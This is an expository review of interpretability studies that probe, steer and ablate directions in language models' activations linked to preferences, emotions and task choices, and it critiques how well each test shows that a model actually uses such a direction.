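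A direction is a much better candidate for one the model uses if activations vary along it without steering, it predicts the choice on balanced prompts, and steering along it changes the choice. This still isn't proof, since the mixture of c and d in the MLP example passes all three checks.

### How far should the push go?

A steering coefficient is hard to interpret without a natural distance to compare it with. For choices, a convenient unit is the gap along v between the mean activations of the two choices. This gap is 2 along B, so steering by one gap reverses the choice. By comparison, Srivastav added five gaps to switch Qwen's language.

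Many studies instead give the coefficient as a share of the activation's length. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used coefficients of up to 128 in Qwen3-32B, where the average length of the residual stream vector was 202 at layer 24 and 355 at layer 48. Their largest shift was therefore 36% to 63% of that length. This share shows that the shift is large, but not how it compares with the natural range along the steered direction. In the invented model, a shift of 2 in any direction is about 20% of the activation's length, but it covers the whole natural range of B and only a tenth of the range of A, and it goes far outside the range of d.

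Large pushes also damage the model's output. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured this separately from the change in preference. For each prompt they took two answers with opposite leanings, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review, and calculated

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. Suppose steering changes P₊ from 0.3 to 0.03 and P₋ from 0.1 to 0.001. The preference rises from log 3 to log 30, which looks like a success. But the two acceptable answers together have fallen from 40% of the probability to about 3%, so the model will nearly always write something else.

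In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference typically grew in proportion to the coefficient for small pushes, then flattened for larger ones. Utility peaked near a coefficient of zero and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that utility declines because large pushes move activations away from the region that later layers were trained to process. Curves based on this idea fit their measurements well, but the equations also assume that preference and utility are independent, which a good fit doesn't directly test.

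Small coefficients are therefore more informative about ordinary processing. Where the effect is proportional to the coefficient, the slope corresponds to w · v, and multiplying it by the natural gap gives a rough estimate of how much the direction contributes to differences in choice between typical prompts. Researchers should plot the whole curve and mark the natural gap on it, so readers can see whether choices change inside the natural range or only far beyond it.

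### What a random direction can rule out

Mráz and Shenk wanted to change whether Qwen3-32B favours immediate or long-term options. They built a direction from questions with two possible continuations, such as "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years". They averaged the activations over each continuation's tokens, then subtracted the mean for short-term continuations from the mean for long-term ones.

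Adding the direction at layer 44 to the last prompt token and every generated token changed the model's choices on 100 new questions. Without steering, the model chose the long-term option 76.8% of the time. This rose to 93.1% at a coefficient of 128 and fell to 33.7% at −128, a difference of 59.4 percentage points. On 300 questions without explicit time words, the largest difference was 36.5 points. A random vector of the same length, perpendicular to the original direction, shifted choices by at most 5.6 points on the first set and 5.5 on the second.

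The two kinds of figure may not be directly comparable, since 59.4 is the distance between the two extremes. Measured from the unsteered model, the changes on the first set were 43.1 points down and 16.3 points up. Both are still well above 5.6, so general disturbance can't explain the result.

Having a larger effect than a random direction is fairly weak evidence that the model uses the steering direction. In 2,560 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with w, the direction that the output responds to. A vector with a cosine of 0.2 would have about ten times the effect, even though 96% of its squared length would have no effect on the choice. The random control shows that the chosen direction is unusually effective, but most of that direction could still be irrelevant to the choice.

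Steering with directions for unrelated concepts is a harder test. Researchers could use a direction that separates formal from casual prompts, or one topic from another, and move activations along each by the same number of natural gaps. If those directions change choices as much as the proposed preference direction does, the label "preference" isn't justified. Steering along the proposed preference direction also shouldn't change answers to unrelated questions, such as sums and spelling.

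Mráz and Shenk tested their direction on a different kind of choice, between money now and money later. They varied the ratio between the sums, the delay and the absolute amounts, for 768 prompts per setting. They used the answers to estimate how many times larger the later sum had to be before the model was indifferent. At layer 40, this ratio averaged 2.67 without steering, so the model needed about $267 later to give up $100 now. The ratio averaged 8.34 with steering at −128 and 1.12 at 128. With a ten-year delay, it was more than 56 times as high at one extreme of steering as at the other.

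Across layers, the average ratio was 4.6 to 14.5 times as high under strong short-term steering as under strong long-term steering. For random vectors, this factor ranged from 0.39 to 1.69, with no consistent tendency to raise or lower the ratio. The direction came from texts about plans and priorities, so its effect on choices about money is good evidence that it involves time.

The direction may encode more than time. One short-term continuation was about containing damage and its long-term counterpart was about redesigning a system, so the two also differ in urgency and abstraction. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that they may be steering a broader style of answer. When they tried the direction on travel planning, moderate long-term steering increased the share of common-sense checks that the model's itineraries passed, while short-term steering and the strongest long-term steering reduced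 it. Because the direction changes the quality of itineraries as well as choices between sums of money, it does more than set how the model weighs now against later.

### Steering along PC1 itself

The clearest case of steering along a direction from a projection plot is the judgment axis that Lu and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B, using statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." This axis is PC1 of the activations at layer 28 and the last prompt token. It explains 26.3% of the variance and has a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decision to support or oppose a statement. No other component they examined had an absolute correlation above 0.3.

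They then added PC1 to the activations in other tasks. Steering in the positive direction made the model more likely to support the 175 statements and to judge 175 news headlines as positive. When given a meaningless context, the steered model was also more likely to pick the favourable word from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", whichever word came first. Steering had no significant effect on 20 neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". The effects on statements and headlines appeared in all eight models tested, which came from four families.

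The coefficients don't show how large these pushes are compared with natural variation. For each layer, Lu and colleagues took the widest range of coefficients over which average support rose steadily, then rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. Steering was therefore certain to affect value judgments within that range. The effects on headlines and words are better evidence, because the choice of range didn't guarantee them.

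The size of the effects is also hard to judge. The slope for headlines was 0.734 when the model chose between two labels and 0.839 when it gave a rating. With responses scaled from 0 to 1, even a response that jumped from 0 to 1 at the midpoint would have a slope of only 0.68 over the 11 coefficients tested. The reported slopes are higher, so they are probably standardised, which would mean they measure how consistently responses followed the coefficient rather than how far the responses moved.

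Their methods describe neither ablating the axis nor steering along random directions. The neutral words partly make up for the missing random control, since they show that steering along the axis doesn't change every choice. But they test only one direction, and many others might also affect "correct" against "incorrect" more than "apple" against "banana". Steering along random directions on the same questions would check this. An ablation would test whether the model can still reach its ordinary verdicts without PC1. Patching the PC1 coordinate from an opposed statement into a supported one would test a shift of the size that occurs naturally between statements.

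### Is the axis about value, agreement or "yes"?

Lu and colleagues call PC1 the Valence-Assent Axis because they think it encodes both how good something is and whether the model accepts a claim. As part of their evidence, they computed a second axis, the first principal component of activations from questions such as whether "a" comes before "b" in the alphabet. When they projected those activations onto both axes, the two sets of coordinates correlated at 0.995.

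That correlation is weak evidence that the axes are similar, because coordinates along any two directions that separate the same two clusters will correlate strongly. In the original version of the invented model, the activations are (10, 1) and (−10, −1), so coordinates along A and B correlate perfectly although the axes are perpendicular. When Lu and colleagues compared the entries of the two vectors directly, the correlation was 0.640. In the comparison with an axis for the valence of single words, the coordinates correlated at 0.964 and the vectors at 0.556. Both vector correlations are far above chance in thousands of dimensions, so the axes share a component, but they also differ substantially.

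The shared component could encode at least three things: that something is good, that a claim is true, or that the answer should be an affirmative word. The table shows how positive steering should affect the answer in each case.

| Question | Value | Agreement | Habit of affirming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this headline positive? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is this headline negative? | no | yes | yes |
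| Is this headline negative? Answer "no" if it is and "yes" if it isn't. | yes | no | yes |

Most of the published tests resemble the top row, where the three interpretations agree. In the statement task, "A" always meant support. In the headline task, "M" always meant positive, and the high end of the rating scale was always the favourable end. The axes from the lettered and numbered versions of the statement task were similar, with a correlation of 0.761. Changing the labels rules out a simple preference for the letter "A", but it doesn't distinguish between the three interpretations.

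In more useful experiments, Lu and colleagues steered the model while it answered factual questions such as "Do more than 20% of Americans have passports?" Positive steering favoured "yes" and negative steering favoured "no", regardless of which was correct. "Yes" is not a better outcome than "no" for a question like this, so the results are better explained by agreement or a habit of affirming than by value.

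Steering also changed the model's reasoning. When asked whether "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the steered model claimed that "i" comes before "h". In another task, it had to evaluate claims such as "Aliens have visited Earth" in its own words, without choosing a label. As the coefficient rose, both its conclusions and the reasons preceding them moved from opposition to support. Agreement explains these results better than a habit of writing "yes", which would not easily change the reasoning.

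The arguments got worse at the ends of the range. A judging model rated 66.7% of them as both factually correct and consistent with the conclusion at −1, and 36.7% at 1. Steering may therefore work partly by making the model worse at using what it knows, even within a range where the average verdict changes smoothly.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-3B, the axis evidently follows the answer that the model is about to give to an alphabet question, rather than the correct answer. Lu and colleagues measured this by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the axis ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Gemma-2-9B answered only 51% of the questions correctly, and its coordinates on the axis predicted its own answers perfectly (1.000) but the correct answers much less well (0.706). Qwen2.5-3B showed a similar gap. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, the axis instead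 predicted the correct answers (0.999) better than the model's own (0.938).

The evidence for value comes mainly from words. Some of the word pairs, such as "correct" and "incorrect", express agreement as much as value, so separate results for each pair would help. "Gain" and "loss", also in the word list, would make a cleaner test.

The steering results are evidence that a direction can control whether the model endorses what it reads, but they are weak evidence of a preference between options. If the direction encoded value and steering raised the value of a car and of a sum of money equally, the choice between them shouldn't change.

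### Steering one option and not the other

Researchers can avoid that problem by steering only the tokens that describe one of the options. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, using directions for emotions.

The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations for that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then ran PCA on emotionally neutral conversations and treated the directions of largest variance as unwanted, removing enough of them from each emotion vector to cover half of the variance in those conversations.

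To measure preferences, the team had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and converted the results to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. In separate prompts that mentioned a single activity, the activity's coordinate on the "blissful" vector correlated with its Elo score at 0.71. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74.

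Half of the activities were then steered at their own tokens, and the other half were left unchanged. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo ratings by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity that was evenly matched with another before steering would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

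The team repeated this with 35 emotion vectors at the same strength. The better a vector's coordinate predicted preference, the more steering with it raised preference, with a correlation of 0.85. This is a stronger control than a random direction, because every vector encodes a real concept and general damage to the model wouldn't push choices in opposite directions in the predicted order. However, many of the emotions presumably share a contrast between pleasant and unpleasant, so the vectors are not independent tests.

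Steering added a large vector, half the average length of the residual stream vector, in several middle layers. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) gives the natural range of the activities' "blissful" coordinates in the original plots as about −0.02 to 0.04. If these are cosines, as they seem to be, the whole range is about 6% of the residual stream vector's length, and steering moved the activations roughly eight times as far. If the effect scales linearly, the natural range would account for about 25 Elo points, compared with nearly 1,900 between the two extreme activities above. This rough estimate would be too low if the effect flattens at large coefficients, as Xu and colleagues found for other concepts. But it illustrates how a direction can predict preferences well and change them strongly when steered, even though its natural variation contributes little.

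Steering an activity's tokens could also change what the model takes the activity to be. With the "hostile" direction added, the model might treat formatting a table as part of something malicious. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked at how steering affects the model's understanding of the options, and they were right to check this. If the "hostile" direction represents an evaluation, adding it should make the activity less attractive while the model still describes the activity correctly.

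Hong's post repeats the experiment in Llama 3.1 8B and finds almost the same correlations with preference, 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile", but very different steering effects. Steering with "content" lowered preference for the steered activities by 4.6 points, and steering with "hostile" raised it by 0.7. Only 3 of 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction, and the correlation between prediction and effect was −0.962.

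Hong treats the strength of that correlation as confirmation that the vectors control preference, and attributes the reversed sign to safety training. In Hong's explanation, positive emotions raise the preference for helpful activities but lower the preference for unsafe ones by more, so the average falls. However, an earlier, smaller version of the experiment found the expected signs for all ten vectors tested in the same model, which counts against this explanation. The change of sign may therefore depend on how the vectors were built.

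Llama's narrower range of Elo scores can explain only part of why the effects were so small. Hong points out that the range is 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but that would reduce 212 points to about 59, not to 4.6. Some of the remaining difference may come from steering in one layer, whereas the original steered in several. A correlation near −1 shows that the effects came in a regular order, not that they were large enough to matter.

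### A signal that researchers can read but not write

Researchers may be unable to control a choice through activations that predict something about it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid, collecting a key to open a door. At each step the model reasoned in text and then moved up, down, left or right.

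A non-linear probe on the last 12 or so tokens of a stretch of reasoning predicted how settled the model's choice among the four moves was, with a rank correlation of 0.771. A baseline using only the length of the reasoning reached 0.644, which means much of the signal was available without looking inside the model.

The team next added a direction associated with a particular move to the same tokens. The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same length. Replacing a low-dimensional part of the activations with values from another stretch of reasoning never produced the intended move, while replacing all of the activations produced it in 20.8% of cases. By contrast, a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct made it switch in 62.5% of cases when the model was at least 95% confident, and in every case when it was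 less than 70% confident.

Okcu and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the model ignores the information. They tested only some layers and directions, and they had no direction already known to work in this model, so they couldn't check whether their steering method could work at all.

The two halves of the experiment also tested different things, since the probe detects how decided the model is, while steering tried to change which move it would make. Successful steering along a direction for decisiveness should strengthen or weaken the current favourite, not replace it with a particular alternative. Replacing every activation at those tokens redirected only a fifth of the choices, so the model was probably using earlier parts of its reasoning too.

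### When the same push has the opposite effect

A direction may also have the expected effect in one context and the opposite effect in another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the token before the answer to predict whether the model would say "yes" or "no" to factual questions. They included prompts that told the model to give the opposite of the real answer, so that the direction would not depend on the usual link between the true answer and the model's answer.

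With no previous conversation, steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After a conversation in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no" to the same questions. After another conversation, about whether the model was conscious, steering affected its answers to questions on that topic in roughly the same way as it had with no previous conversation.

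A model can still be using a direction when the effect of steering along it reverses, because a positive coordinate can favour different options in different contexts. Suppose the invented model's score were 5BC, where C is 1 in an ordinary prompt and −1 after a certain conversation. The model would use B in both contexts, but raising B would favour the first option in the ordinary prompt and the second option after the conversation. Averaging the effect over both contexts would make steering appear to do nothing.

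Lampinen and colleagues note that this experiment concerns the token before the answer, whereas their main results concern how the model represents an answer once it has appeared. The steering result therefore doesn't establish what causes the changes in those later representations. It does show that preference studies should repeat steering after conversations that could change the model's role or apparent values, and report each context separately. One successful test in a long conversation isn't enough, because testing only the consciousness conversation would not have revealed the reversal in the other one.

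## What do the tests say about a direction fitted to a model's task choices?

Gilg and colleagues ran nearly all the tests described so far on a single direction in two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. The direction is the weight vector of a probe rather than a principal component. They trained the probe to predict which tasks a model prefers.

### From task choices to a direction

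The study used 6,000 tasks from five collections, which cover real user requests, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that put values in conflict. The team gave the language model two tasks at a time, and it named the one it would do and then did it. The team then used a Thurstonian model to estimate a utility for each task from these choices.

They then gave the model each task on its own and recorded the residual stream at the token that closes the user's turn. For Gemma, the main probe used layer 32 of 62. It is a ridge regression, which finds the weights w and constant c that minimise

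Σᵢ (uᵢ − w · xᵢ − c)² + α|w|²

where uᵢ is the utility of task i and xᵢ is its activation. Gemma's activations have 5,376 coordinates and the probe trained on only 4,000 tasks, so the last term penalises large weights to limit overfitting. The strength of the penalty made little difference. Values of α from 1,000 to about 21,500 gave correlations between 0.862 and 0.870 on validation tasks.

On held-out tasks, the Gemma probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867. When the team left a whole topic out of training and tested on it, the correlation was still 0.834, so the probe doesn't depend much on vocabulary specific to one topic. The team also trained the same kind of probe on vectors from a separate text encoder with 8 billion parameters. This baseline probe did worse for both models, and the gap was wider on unseen topics.

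The choice of encoder affects how strong the baseline is. An earlier account of the project on the forum LessWrong, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used an encoder with only 22 million parameters, which reached a correlation of 0.35 on unseen topics. A reader objected that this was too weak to be a fair baseline. The larger encoder then did almost as well as activations from Gemma's pre-trained version, which had reached 0.63. That version had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so it probably has no settled preferences between tasks. Gilg and colleagues also found that probes at layer 2 reach about 0.6, before the model has done much computation. A good description of a task therefore seems to be enough for a correlation of around 0.6. Evidence that the direction represents an evaluation has to come from the improvement beyond that, and from what happens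 when the preference changes.

### Does the score follow a change of preference?

To change preferences without changing the tasks, the researchers added sentences such as "You hate cheese" to the prompt. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports results for eight topics, including cats and gardening. On tasks about the topic in the prompt, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often Gemma chose the task. The researchers also fitted new utilities under these prompts, which correlated at only 0.11 with the original utilities. The original probe's predictions from activations recorded under the same prompts correlated at 0.63 with the new utilities.

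Some prompts set two preferences against each other. For example, the model read that it loved maths and found cheese boring, and the task was a maths problem about cheese. The changes in score and choice still correlated at 0.88 on the affected tasks.

In the most precise version of the test, Gilg and colleagues changed only the last sentence of a ten-sentence biography, from "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" to "You find TED talks on AI painfully dull". They then compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two biographies. The matching task ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both biographies name the topic, so the mention alone can't explain the result. But a direction that encoded only whether the prompt is positive about a topic would also produce it. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't hold every descriptive feature of the context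 fixed.

The most striking result came from a prompt describing Damien Kross, a character who enjoys suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. The team took about 500 harmful requests, each with a harmless rewrite, and read the probe's score at the end of an answer they had placed in the model's turn. Without a persona, harmful items scored lower than harmless ones, with a gap of −4.52. Under the evil persona, they scored higher, with a gap of +1.15. The sign would not have changed if the probe tracked only a fixed description of the request. The text encoder showed no such reversal when given the same persona prompts.

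However, the gap reversed only in Gemma, and only at the end of the answer. At the end of the user's turn, where the probe was trained, the gap narrowed in both models but didn't reverse. The text encoder also separated harmful from harmless requests better than the probe did there. So the score can reverse when a preference does, but in most of the cases tested it moved only part of the way.

### A score that stays close to the old preferences

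The same partial movement appears with other personas. Gilg and colleagues wrote prompts for six personas with different tastes, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian. They trained a separate probe for each persona and for the default assistant, then tested each probe on activations recorded under the other personas. The probes' predictions had an average correlation of about 0.44 with the new persona's utilities. In all 42 combinations, they were more accurate than assuming that the new persona likes whatever the old one liked. That assumption is easy to beat for the evil persona, because its preferences tend to be the opposite of the assistant's.

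Leaving out the assistant, 30 combinations remain. In these, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the preferences of the persona the model was playing, but at 0.67 with those of the persona the probe was trained on. So when the persona changed, the predictions moved towards the new preferences but stayed closer to the old ones. The probe may combine a part that follows the current preference with a larger part that describes the tasks. This conjecture fits another of the team's results. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71. A description of the tasks that predicts one persona's choices is less useful for predicting several personas' choices, so training on several would give it less weight in the probe.

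Transfer failed when the persona came from training instead of a prompt. After the team fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe at 0.05 with the assistant's, although each probe predicted its own character's preferences well (0.94 and 0.71). In the abstract on the ICML website, Gilg and colleagues call the representation "largely shared across personas". In the latest version, they claim only that some preference information transfers between prompted personas, which is a fairer summary. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* likewise found that directions for traits such as assertiveness differ with the active persona, and warns that probes may be less accurate for personas other than the default assistant.

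### Steering one task against another

To test whether the direction can change choices, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, added the direction at the tokens of one and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. At layer 23, the probability that the model chose the steered task ranged from about 0.01 at one end of the coefficient range to about 0.99 at the other. Random directions had no effect. The researchers had picked layer 23 in a sweep over 50 pairs and then ran a separate evaluation, so the result isn't just due to choosing the layer that happened to score best in the sweep.

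The same direction, learned from the assistant alone, also steered every prompted persona. For the evil persona, the probability ranged from 0.06 to 0.94 when the researchers steered both tasks in opposite directions, and from 0.26 to 0.72 when they steered only one. The pushes were small for a steering experiment, at 5% of the activation's length in the sweep, a tenth of the share that Sofroniew and colleagues used with emotion vectors.

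Steering had a much weaker effect in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* than in the later paper. The effect peaked at 3% of the activation's length, where steering shifted the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points. Even if the shift was that large in each direction, the full range would be about 34 points, compared with 98 in the later paper. Steering along a random direction shifted choices by −0.8 points on average.

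The earlier report used a direction from layer 31, trained at the token that opens the model's turn, and a smaller push. The later paper used layer 23, the token that closes the user's turn, and pushes of up to 5%. Of these three changes, the layer probably matters most. When the team applied a push of the same relative size at one layer after another, the effect rose sharply from layer 17, peaked at layer 23 and disappeared above layer 35. They report that steering works well from layer 17 to layer 26, a range that excludes layer 31. By layer 31, the model may already have passed on most of the information it uses from the task's tokens.

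The choice of pairs may have contributed too. The earlier report tested 300 pairs in which Gemma chose each task between 20% and 80% of the time, averaged over both orders. This includes pairs where Gemma always chose whichever task came first. In those pairs, the push has to overcome a bias toward the first task rather than tip a close decision between the two.

One result in the earlier report fits less well with the idea that the direction encodes how favourable a task is. When the model rated a single task instead of choosing between two, steering at the task's tokens did not noticeably change the rating, while steering at the start of the model's turn changed ratings in two of three formats. If the task's tokens carried an evaluation that the model uses, raising it should have improved the rating as well as the task's chance of being chosen. The layer may again explain the missing effect,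 and repeating the ratings experiment at layer 23 would help test this.

Gilg and colleagues say that their main experiments act on one shared axis, although the experiments use different layers. This is well supported for the late layers, since probes from about layer 26 onwards point in similar directions. Probes at layers 2 to 17 are nearly perpendicular to these late ones. Layer 23 falls just before the late range, so the direction that steers best may differ somewhat from the one that predicts best.

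### Removing the direction changes almost nothing

If Gemma relied on this direction to choose, removing it should change many choices. Gilg and colleagues removed it at every token, at layers 23, 25 and 32, and the model's most common choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing random directions at the same layers changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same.

They favor the explanation that the choice is spread over enough other directions that the model doesn't need this one. They support this with a separate test, in which they removed the probe's direction from the recorded activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe predicted held-out utilities almost as well, and the same happened over several rounds of removal and retraining. The second direction also tracked the preferences of different personas about as well as the original, with a median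 correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58.

The invented model can reproduce the combination of strong steering and weak ablation. Suppose it holds ten copies of B, each 1 or −1, and computes

score = 0.5 × (B₁ + B₂ + … + B₁₀)

When every copy is 1, the score is 5. Removing B₁ lowers it to 4.5, so no choice changes. Steering by shifting B₁ by −20 changes the score to −5 and reverses the choice, but that shift is ten times the natural gap between 1 and −1. B₁ also predicts every choice and follows every change of preference. The model uses B₁, but B₁ contributes only a tenth of the score.

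Redundancy doesn't explain all the results, though. Only the original direction predicted preferences well across topics. After the researchers removed it, new probes worked on the topics they were trained on but failed on unseen ones. The researchers conclude that the directions these probes found encode topic-specific features. If so, Gemma made nearly all its usual choices without the only direction known to carry a preference signal common to all topics. It may choose mainly by using many topic-specific features, or the general signal may remain in a form that a linear probe can't read.

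Removing the direction may also have had effects that were too small to change a choice, and the agreement figure counts only changed choices. Testing pairs of tasks that the model prefers almost equally, or reporting the difference in logits between the two options, would show such effects.

Gilg and colleagues suggest that removing random directions had a stronger effect because it can disrupt directions that the model actually uses. They also mention that removing any one of 5,376 dimensions may be too small a change to matter, but this can't fully explain the results, because the random removals did have an effect.

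Another possible explanation, though a conjecture, is that the coordinate along each removed direction was set to zero instead of to its mean. Suppose every activation contains one huge constant entry of 1,000, like those that Sun and colleagues found in other models, and the informative rest has length 100. A random unit vector has entries of about 1/√5376, or 0.014, so its dot product with the activation is typically about 14, nearly all of it from the constant. Removing the random direction then adds a disturbance of length 14, spread over all the entries, compared with about 1.4 if there were no constant. A ridge probe gives the constant entry no weight, because a constant can't help predict anything, so removing the probe's direction would disturb the activation much less. Setting the coordinate along each direction to its mean, and reporting how far each removal moved the activations,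 would test this explanation.

### What does the end of the prompt carry?

The researchers also used activation patching to find out where Gemma stores its choice. They gave it the same two tasks in both orders, copied the residual stream at the end of the user's turn from one run into the other, and checked whether the model switched to the other task. When they patched all layers, it switched in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. Patching a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, changed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and again had almost no effect at layer 35.

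If a model has a consistent preference, such a switch is evidence that the copied activation carries a signal about position. Suppose the model prefers writing a story to formatting a table, whichever comes first. The story is first in the prompt that receives the patch and second in the source prompt. If the copied activation encoded "the story", the model would still pick the story, but if it encoded "the second task", the model would switch to the table.

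Gilg and colleagues interpret the switches differently. In a follow-up on 200 cases, the basic patch changed about 84% of choices. It still changed about 75% of them when the tasks were renamed from "A" and "B" to "1" and "2", so the signal isn't just the answer letter. When both tasks were replaced with unrelated ones, the rate fell to about 31%. They attribute about 31 of the 84 percentage points to position, and the other 53 to a signal for the preferred task that works only when that task is present.

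This division is hard to reconcile with the design. As the example shows, a signal for the preferred task can cause a switch only in pairs where the model's choice depends on the order. The drop may also have a simpler cause. With two unrelated tasks, about half of the model's choices will already be in the position the patch favours, so the patch can't switch them. A purely positional signal would then produce about half of 84%, or 42%, which isn't far from 31%. This is again a conjecture, and it fails if the researchers selected the new pairs so that the model's choice was always in the position the patch doesn't favour.

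On either interpretation, the end of the prompt seems to hold a commitment to one of the two options at layers 28 to 34. Steering at the task's tokens works best a little earlier, at layers 17 to 26. This order would fit Gemma evaluating each task where it is described and then recording its decision at the end. But these patches replaced the whole activation, so they don't show whether the probe's direction carries anything from the earlier stage to the later one.

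### A better probe that barely steers

The probe predicted utilities even better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering along its direction barely changed Qwen's choices. Gilg and colleagues suggest architecture as one explanation. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so steering at one layer may work differently. They also suggest that a smaller model may compress its preferences into a shared space that a larger model has room to divide up. Alternatively, the direction in Qwen may encode something that correlates with preference but has little influence on the choice.

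The published results don't show which of these is correct. The steering method could also be at fault, as it could in Okcu and colleagues' experiment. The Qwen results do show that a high correlation is weak evidence that steering will work.

### What else could the direction encode?

Gilg and colleagues argue against the explanation that the direction measures obedience to the persona prompt. They gave the evil persona pairs of one harmful and one harmless task, and applied positive steering to one task's tokens. The model picked the steered task, even when it was the harmless one. If steering had made the persona more obedient, the model should have picked the harmful task more often whichever task was steered. Steering also worked nearly as well when the persona prompt appeared in an earlier turn, and it worked for the assistant, which has no persona prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant's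 probe also transferred to characters created by fine-tuning, although the comparison used the best of several layers for each character.

These results count strongly against general obedience, but they leave open a narrower version, in which the direction marks a task as one that suits the character the model is playing. Steering would then make a harmless task seem suitable even for the evil persona. A language model has to track what a character would plausibly do in order to continue a text, so it could compute suitability without evaluating the task for itself. This explanation is a conjecture, and it overlaps heavily with preference because characters usually do what they like. Researchers could separate the two by describing an accountant who hates spreadsheets but spends every day on them, so that spreadsheet tasks suit the character without being preferred.

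A reader of *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* raised a related possibility, that the direction might mark whatever the next part of the text will be about. The reply was that the probe was trained on prompts with one task and no choice. This makes that explanation less likely for the probe's predictions, but doesn't fully rule it out for steering, where the model chooses between two tasks and steering could make one of them more prominent.

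The direction may also be part of a broader signal for what is good or true, like the Valence-Assent Axis that Lu and colleagues found with PCA. Gilg and colleagues report that the probe, though trained only on task choices, also separated true claims from false ones in Gemma. At the end of the user's turn, true claims scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones. Under a prompt describing a compulsive liar who is disgusted by accuracy, the gap reversed to −1.84. The reversal could reflect evaluation, because such a liar might value falsehood, or agreement, because the liar would assert the false claims and deny the true ones. The team also used a plain instruction to state the opposite of every claim, with no mention of liking or disliking anything. If that instruction reverses the gap just as strongly, agreement is the better explanation.

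Researchers could help distinguish an evaluation from a "select this" signal by steering one of two tasks upwards and asking the model which it would rather avoid. The model should name the steered task less often if the direction encodes how favourable a task is, and more often if the direction encodes selection or agreement.

### Existence and dependence

Gilg and colleagues claim only that an evaluative representation exists. For Gemma, the evidence is good by their three criteria. The biographies and the reversal under the evil persona make it unlikely that the direction encodes a fixed description of the tasks, and steering gave nearly complete control of the choice. The null ablation result doesn't contradict the claim, because the model could have other copies of the representation. The evidence that the representation is evaluative is weaker, because a representation of suitability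 to the character, or of agreement, would produce most of the same results. For Qwen, the direction meets the criteria for prediction and for following preferences, but not the one for steering.

The evidence suggests that Gemma's ordinary choices don't depend much on this direction. Only the ablation changed the direction's natural values and nothing else, and it left almost every choice the same. Steering doesn't show whether ordinary choices depend on the direction, because it adds values that the prompts didn't produce.

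Coordinate patching would test dependence more directly. Researchers could run the same pair of tasks after "You adore cheese" and after "You hate cheese", copy only the coordinate along the direction from one run to the other at the task's tokens in layers 17 to 26, and measure how much of the change in the logit difference this transfers. They could then repeat the test with the subspace spanned by the original direction and the later ones. If the subspace transferred most of the change but the single direction transferred little, Gemma's choices would depend on an evaluation that this direction only partly captures. If neither transferred much, the direction would be one that predicts and can control Gemma's choices but plays little part in how Gemma normally makes them.
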